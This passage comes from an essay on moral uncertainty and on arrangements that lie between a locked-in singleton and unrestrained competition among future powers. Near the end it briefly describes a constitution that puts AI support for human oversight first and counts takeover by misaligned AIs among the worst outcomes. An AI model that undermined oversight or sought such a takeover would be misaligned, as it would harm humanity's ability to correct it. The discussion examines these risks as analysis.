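| 0.3 | 0.9 | Below 67 per cent |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | Below 89 per cent |
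| 0.1 | 0.1 | Never better |

People who are almost certain of their values gain little by waiting, while those who know little but expect to learn a lot can accept a very high risk to do so. People who know little and expect to learn nothing have no reason to wait. People who know the least might be unable to estimate the probabilities. If *p* could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8 and *q* anywhere from 0.8 to 0.95, the acceptable risk could be from zero to 68 per cent.

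A fanatic who felt certain of his values would conclude from this formula that he should lock them in immediately. The probabilities therefore have to reflect the evidence, not how certain anyone feels, and history gives us reason to doubt our moral views. MacAskill and colleagues point out that past generations committed terrible wrongs, such as slavery, partly because of false moral beliefs, and that it would be very surprising if ours were the first to get morality broadly right.

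But waiting helps only if the new evidence is good enough to change the decision. In another of their examples, a foundation has $10 million to spend on either malaria nets or better conditions for hens, and its leader has only a 1 per cent credence that the hens' conditions matter morally. If the weight of philosophical argument is right 90 per cent of the time, she should be willing to pay about $2.3 million to find out which side it supports. If it is right 75 per cent of the time, she should pay only up to about $300,000, and at 70 per cent she should pay nothing, because she would fund the nets whatever she learned.

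The one-third threshold also holds only if locking in the wrong values is no worse than losing the choice. If the wrong values were worth −1, locking in now would be worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and waiting would be better if the risk were below 75 per cent.

The option value of waiting is the value of keeping the choice open. In the earlier example with three theories, if the person choosing could wait and learn for certain which theory was right, she would choose the competitive future if it was pluralism and the locked future otherwise. Her expected score would be 0.5 × 60 + 0.3 × 70 + 0.2 × (−10) = 49, which is 15 more than she gets by choosing now. If losing the choice while she waited left her with the competitive future as scored in the table, she could accept up to a 75 per cent risk of losing it. If it left her with a future worth 0, the limit would be about 31 per cent.

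Unrestrained competition can close options as surely as lock-in does, so allowing it is not a way to postpone the choice. Settlers could scatter too far to coordinate, locust-like expanders could claim most of the territory, or selection could remove everyone who would have wanted a different future. Locking in a singleton at least requires someone to decide to do it, whereas competition could close options without anyone deciding or noticing. If the risk of this were 1 per cent per century, the cumulative risk would reach one third in about 4,000 years. At 10 per cent per century, it would take less than 400. How long people can safely wait therefore depends on whether their institutions can keep that risk low.

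### When neither future is better

Every method so far assumes that, on each theory, one future is better than the other or they are equally good. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that besides being better, worse or equal, an option can be "on a par" with another. Suppose we compare a benevolent, permanent singleton with several self-governing powers and can't call either better. If they were equally good, adding one happy town to the singleton would make it better than the alternative. If one town seems far too small to settle the comparison, the two futures weren't equal.

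On Chang's account, we may be unable to say which future is better even if we lack no information. Each may be worth choosing for different reasons, such as security in one and independence in the other, and people can rationally commit to either. Critics reply that "better" may be vague in such cases, or that we may not know enough to tell which future is better.

A decision is sometimes possible even when one theory rates two options on a par. MacAskill and colleagues suggest trying every set of scores that fits the theory's comparisons, and ranking one option above another only if it comes out ahead on all of them. Suppose a pluralist rates the two futures on a par, and the gap between their scores could be anything from 50 points in favour of the locked future to 50 against. With the original scores for the other two theories, the locked future leads by 5 to 35 points overall, so it ranks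 higher. With the smaller scores for the suffering view, the result ranges from a lead of 26 points to a deficit of 4, so the method gives no answer.

The method has trouble with theories that allow almost no comparisons. If we give even 0.01 per cent credence to a view on which we can never weigh one person's wellbeing against another's, we could be unable to rank saving a hundred lives above curing a stranger's headache. MacAskill and colleagues would give such a view's scores the same variance as other theories' scores, so that a tiny credence in it has little effect.

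Larry Temkin raises a more basic problem in *Rethinking the Good* (2012), which argues that "better than" may not be transitive. A could be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. The earlier example had a singleton with 1 billion people at a welfare of 80 each. Doubling the population while lowering everyone's welfare to 79 looks like an improvement, and so does doubling it again at 78. After 79 such steps, there are about 6 × 10³² people with a welfare of 1 each, as in an extremely crowded competitive future. Many people would say this is worse than the original singleton.

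Temkin argues that this happens because different considerations matter in different comparisons. Between neighbouring steps, the extra people seem to outweigh a slight loss of quality, but between the two ends, the loss of quality seems decisive. If he is right, no set of scores can represent how good these futures are, because scores always form a ranking. We could then compare two futures directly but not calculate their expected values. When the comparisons form a circle, every future in it is worse than another one in it.

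Many philosophers would rather give up one of the judgements that create the circle. A total utilitarian ranks the final population far above the first. Someone who counts only welfare above a critical level of 5 thinks the steps stop being improvements when welfare reaches 7. Both views avoid the circle, but each rejects a judgement that many people find obvious.

Parity would also weaken the case for waiting. If the two futures are on a par, no later discovery will show that one is better, and somebody will have to commit to one of them. But the people who will live in it might want to make that commitment themselves. Under a locked singleton, the matter would already be settled, and unrestrained competition could leave them with nothing to decide.

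## Arrangements between a locked singleton and open competition

Several proposals would fix part of a civilization's future and leave the rest for later generations to decide. They differ in what they fix and who would have to enforce it.

| Arrangement | What it fixes | What stays open | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| World government | One monopoly on force | Whatever the government permits | The government |
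| Coordination among powers | Limits that the powers agree on | Everything outside the agreements | The powers themselves |
| Defensive advantage | Borders, because attacking costs too much | Each power's way of life | Each power alone |
| Nozick's framework | Everyone's right to leave a community | How each community lives | A minimal state |
| Long reflection | A pause before irreversible choices | The choices themselves | Anyone able to stop early movers |
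| Viatopia | Conditions for steering well | The destination | Not specified |
| Minimal order | Bans on conquest and locust-like expansion | All other aims | A coalition or a central guard |

### Three ways to avoid a future nobody chose

Assadi argues that humanity can avoid an evolutionary future only through one of the first three arrangements. A world government could ban practices that people regret but that give a competitive advantage. It might grow out of bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, which can withhold aid from states but can't use force against them. It might also come from a movement that nobody expects. In 600 AD, someone predicting who would one day rule the Middle East and North Africa would have thought of the Persians and Byzantines and missed the rise of Islam.

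Conquest is another route. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1 per cent to about 15 per cent, and Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration could raise a country's share from 15 per cent to 95. That seems a little high. The ratio of Britain's output to the rest of the world's rose about 17-fold, and the same rise would take a country from 15 per cent to about 76 per cent, which might still be enough for conquest.

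Besides tyranny, the danger of a world government is that it wouldn't last. If it ruled for a million years and then broke up into rival states, competition would still shape most of the future. Assadi also cites Hanson's worry that a government without competitors would slowly decay, as old firms and software do.

Coordination can work without a ruler. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences, divided their waters into numbered spots, and drew lots for starting places. Each boat then moved one spot a day, so everyone got a turn at the best ones. The fishers policed the system themselves.

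Independent powers would find this harder because they can't easily commit to how they will act later. Suppose two countries agree that the first would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and they divide the disputed territory 60 to 40 instead of fighting. The first country is now stronger and can demand more. To deter cheating, each side could deposit money that it forfeits if it is caught. If cheating gains a country 10 units and inspectors catch 80 per cent of cheats, a deposit of more than 12.5 units would be enough. But if the gain from cheating is control of the world, no country could deposit enough, and the winner could seize the deposits anyway.

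Rivals might instead build machines together to enforce their treaties. Each would have to trust a machine that the other had helped design. In a 2015 contest, programmers wrote nuclear inspection software that looked innocent but would secretly help one side cheat. The winning program could accept an object with very little fissile material as a real warhead.

A strong defensive advantage would make agreement unnecessary. Before farmers had ships that could reach the Andaman Islands, the hunter-gatherers there could keep their way of life without competing with anyone. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will isolate groups of galaxies in much the same way. But ships eventually reached the islands, so a defensive advantage can end when technology changes. It may also arrive too late for people who can't compete in the meantime.

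If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these conditions, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defensive advantage),

where each probability assumes that the earlier conditions have failed. Someone who gives each condition an even chance should put the probability of an evolutionary future at 12.5 per cent or more, provided humanity survives. To get this minimum below 1 per cent with equal chances, each condition would have to be more than 78 per cent likely. The true figure could be higher than the minimum, since a world government makes choice possible but might still choose to let competition run.

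### Communities that people can leave

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick proposed a framework for many utopias instead of a single ideal. A minimal state would protect people from force and fraud and ensure that anyone could leave their community. Within those limits, a community could be as strict as its members would accept. Nozick thought that people who hoped to spread their ideal by persuasion could support this framework, and that only those who wanted to force their ideal on everyone had to oppose the framework.

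He reasoned from an imaginary case in which anyone can create a world and anyone in it can leave for another. The worlds would have to compete for members, so each person could expect to receive about as much as they contributed to the others. This protects people with something to offer, but it does much less for someone who would take more from any world than they contributed, unless the members of some world took them in out of kindness.

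The right to leave also doesn't stop selection. If a community doubles its numbers every year by copying its members, and a third of the doubled population then leaves, it still grows by a third each year. If its members love their work, hardly any will leave. Such a community could eventually outnumber all the others and, if the minimal state were democratic, take control of it by voting. Nozick's state could prevent this only by restricting growth, which goes beyond the minimal role he allowed it, or by giving communities votes that didn't depend on their size, which would be hard to defend to billions of people with almost no say.

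### Time to reflect

MacAskill and Ord have promoted the long reflection, a stable period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and debates what makes a good life and a good society. People would put off irreversible choices, such as how to use distant galaxies, until they had thought about them for much longer.

Delaying settlement by even a million years would put very little territory out of reach, but the delay would be hard to enforce. Settlers who left early might be impossible to catch, and they could claim much of the territory whose use everyone else was still discussing. The reflection would therefore need something close to a singleton, at least to control launches. Somebody would also have to decide when the reflection was over, and they could end it when their own side was ahead.

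In *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026), MacAskill treats the long reflection as one version of viatopia, a state of society that is on track for a nearly ideal future, whatever that future turns out to be. He compares such a society to a teenager who doesn't know what to do with her life but can see that a good education will keep her options open. He wants to avoid designing a utopia, which past generations have done badly. He also wants to avoid solving only the most urgent problem, because that approach gives no guidance when many huge problems arise at once.

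MacAskill borrows an idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who listed primary goods that people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. A society might have primary goods too, and MacAskill suggests material abundance, scientific knowledge, low risk of catastrophe, and the ability to trade and to avoid wasteful competition. He adds conditions for choosing well, including keeping many futures possible, encouraging people to reflect on their values, and arranging debates so that better arguments win over time.

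This standard counts against both a locked singleton, which keeps too few futures possible, and unrestrained competition, which fails to prevent waste. Either a reflecting singleton or several powers bound by treaties could meet it. MacAskill says his list is provisional, and it leaves two difficulties unsolved. Abundance and technology are useful for any aim, so they would help a power with locust values as much as anyone. MacAskill also wants viatopian institutions to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them, which is a partial lock-in. If the founders designed the debates badly, that stability would make the mistake hard to correct.

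Some readers of Forethought's newsletter liked the aim but doubted there would be enough time for it, or enough public will to slow down and think.

### Carlsmith's dilemma

At Carlsmith's talk on whether goodness can compete, an audience member suggested a simpler arrangement, in which the powers could agree to allow any values except locust values. Together with a ban on conquest, this would be a minimal order, only one step beyond a fixed peace.

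Carlsmith agreed that the problem would be easier if only a narrow range of values were dangerous. But the order would need a separate rule for people who want to cause suffering, and might need more for others with a competitive advantage, such as those who would lie or exploit workers to get ahead. Another questioner pointed out that the first locusts would probably be only half-locusts. Whatever limit the order set, selection would tend to favour the people just within it.

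This leads to his dilemma. If some values have an advantage over good ones, and their holders have no reason to accept limits, others must either keep such minds from coming into existence or keep them from growing strong. Carlsmith lists what this could involve:

- a ban on creating minds with certain values
- enforced limits on reproduction and space settlement
- enforced limits on technological progress and military power

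He finds these measures frightening and compares them to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because a prophecy said they would overthrow him. The authority would have to judge new minds before they had harmed anyone. It would also need great foresight, because the danger might come from a faction inside it or from a gradual change in its own values. People who ask for such an authority tend to imagine their favourite version, when they might get a tyranny or a stagnant order that can't learn. But leaving competition alone could destroy much of what they wanted to protect.

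In *Consciousness and Competition*, an interview on the ForeCast podcast, Carlsmith argues that we shouldn't trust competition just because it produced us. He imagines small fish giving rise to middle-sized fish, which could in turn give rise to big fish that would eat them. The middle-sized fish can be glad the process produced them and still have good reason to stop it there.

Another hope is that any mind intelligent enough to win would also discover what is good and care about it. Carlsmith replies by imagining a branch of mathematics in which being wrong makes a mind more powerful. Selection for intelligence would generally favour minds that get mathematics right, but strong enough selection for power would favour minds that get that branch wrong. Competition could likewise eliminate concern for moral truth if that concern made minds less competitive, even if the truth were easy to find.

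A more practical reply is to limit growth without regulating minds. Suppose a society that reinvests everything can grow by 10 per cent a decade, while one that also spends something on music and friendship can grow by 9 per cent. If no society may grow by more than 9 per cent, giving up music and friendship brings no advantage. Inspectors would have to measure what each society owned, but not judge anyone's values.

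This would remove the most disturbing power from the list, though the limit has to suit the slowest society that people want to protect. After a thousand years, a society growing by 9 per cent a decade would still have grown about 42 times as much as one growing by 5 per cent. Lowering the limit to 5 per cent would fix that but slow down the faster societies. Measuring growth would also require inspectors in every star system, and if they had the power to enforce the limit, they might also be able to rule the societies they inspected.

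The ForeCast interviewer suggested that everyone else could form a coalition against the locusts. Carlsmith found this plausible, but he was uneasy about treating anyone as the enemy of civilization and wanted bargains to include as many parties as possible. People who want other things as well as growth might accept a deal, though they would have a stronger bargaining position because waste bothers them less.

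A coalition would have to act early. If a locust power started with a thousandth of the coalition's resources and this ratio doubled every 20 years, it would catch up in about 200 years. The coalition would therefore need to watch for challengers permanently, including among its own members. If it could suppress every possible challenger forever, it would already have much of what defines a singleton, even if its members stayed independent in everything else. Carlsmith also thinks people assume too readily that a bargain could hold forever while technology is still changing.

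Another questioner said that Carlsmith's conclusion sounded like what liberal democracies already do, which is to restrain competition in particular ways and otherwise allow it. Carlsmith largely accepted this. The precedent is encouraging but incomplete, because no authority restrains democracies the way they restrain firms inside their borders. A country whose limits on competition made it much weaker than its neighbours might have to give up those limits.

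### Preferences for a plural or a central order

Carlsmith wants a balance between steering the future and leaving it free. He thinks humanity has much moral progress still to make, and that much past learning came from competition nobody directed. He would therefore leave room for deep changes, including some that would make people today uncomfortable. Assadi, who worries about global tyranny, says promoting coordination among many powers may be more promising than promoting a world government.

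Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) take a related view in *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values that the AI developer Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. They write that humanity doesn't have to get everything about the transition to advanced AI right but must avoid mistakes it can't recover from. For now, they want Claude to avoid undermining human oversight and to put this above its other values, so that people can correct an AI whose values turn out to be wrong. They also count a global takeover among the most catastrophic outcomes, whether by AIs with aims contrary to humanity's or by a group of people, Anthropic included, who use AI to seize power illegitimately and without others' cooperation.

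These passages oppose an imposed singleton and values that nobody can correct. They don't count against a world republic that everyone agreed to join and could still reform. They also aren't independent support for Carlsmith's position, because he is one of the constitution's lead authors.

People who favour a singleton doubt that milder arrangements can last. Bostrom argues that a group that restrains itself loses ground to outsiders who don't, and Alexander hopes for a Gardener for similar reasons. The risk also grows with the number of powers. If each of 1,000 powers has an independent 0.01 per cent chance per century of producing locusts, the chance that at least one will do so is about 9.5 per cent per century. Over enough centuries, locusts are almost certain to appear, and the other powers would have to contain them every time.

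But if competition is that hard to control, a singleton might not end it either. Selection would continue among its officials, its provinces and the ideas its people copied from one another. In the interview, Carlsmith says the most pessimistic people think stopping all of this would take total control at every level of society. He doesn't think all of it has to stop, since many kinds of competition are harmless. If he is right, a singleton would need to restrain only the dangerous kinds, which is also what the treaties and coalitions are meant to do.

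A singleton also couldn't prevent competition with civilizations from other planets. Assadi credits Finnveden with the point that the problem returns whenever two civilizations meet. One of Carlsmith's questioners feared that a civilization that had restrained itself would lose to one that hadn't. Carlsmith agreed that it might lose to fully grown power-maximizers, or have to join a wasteful arms race with them. But he guesses that life is so rare that there may be nobody else within reach.
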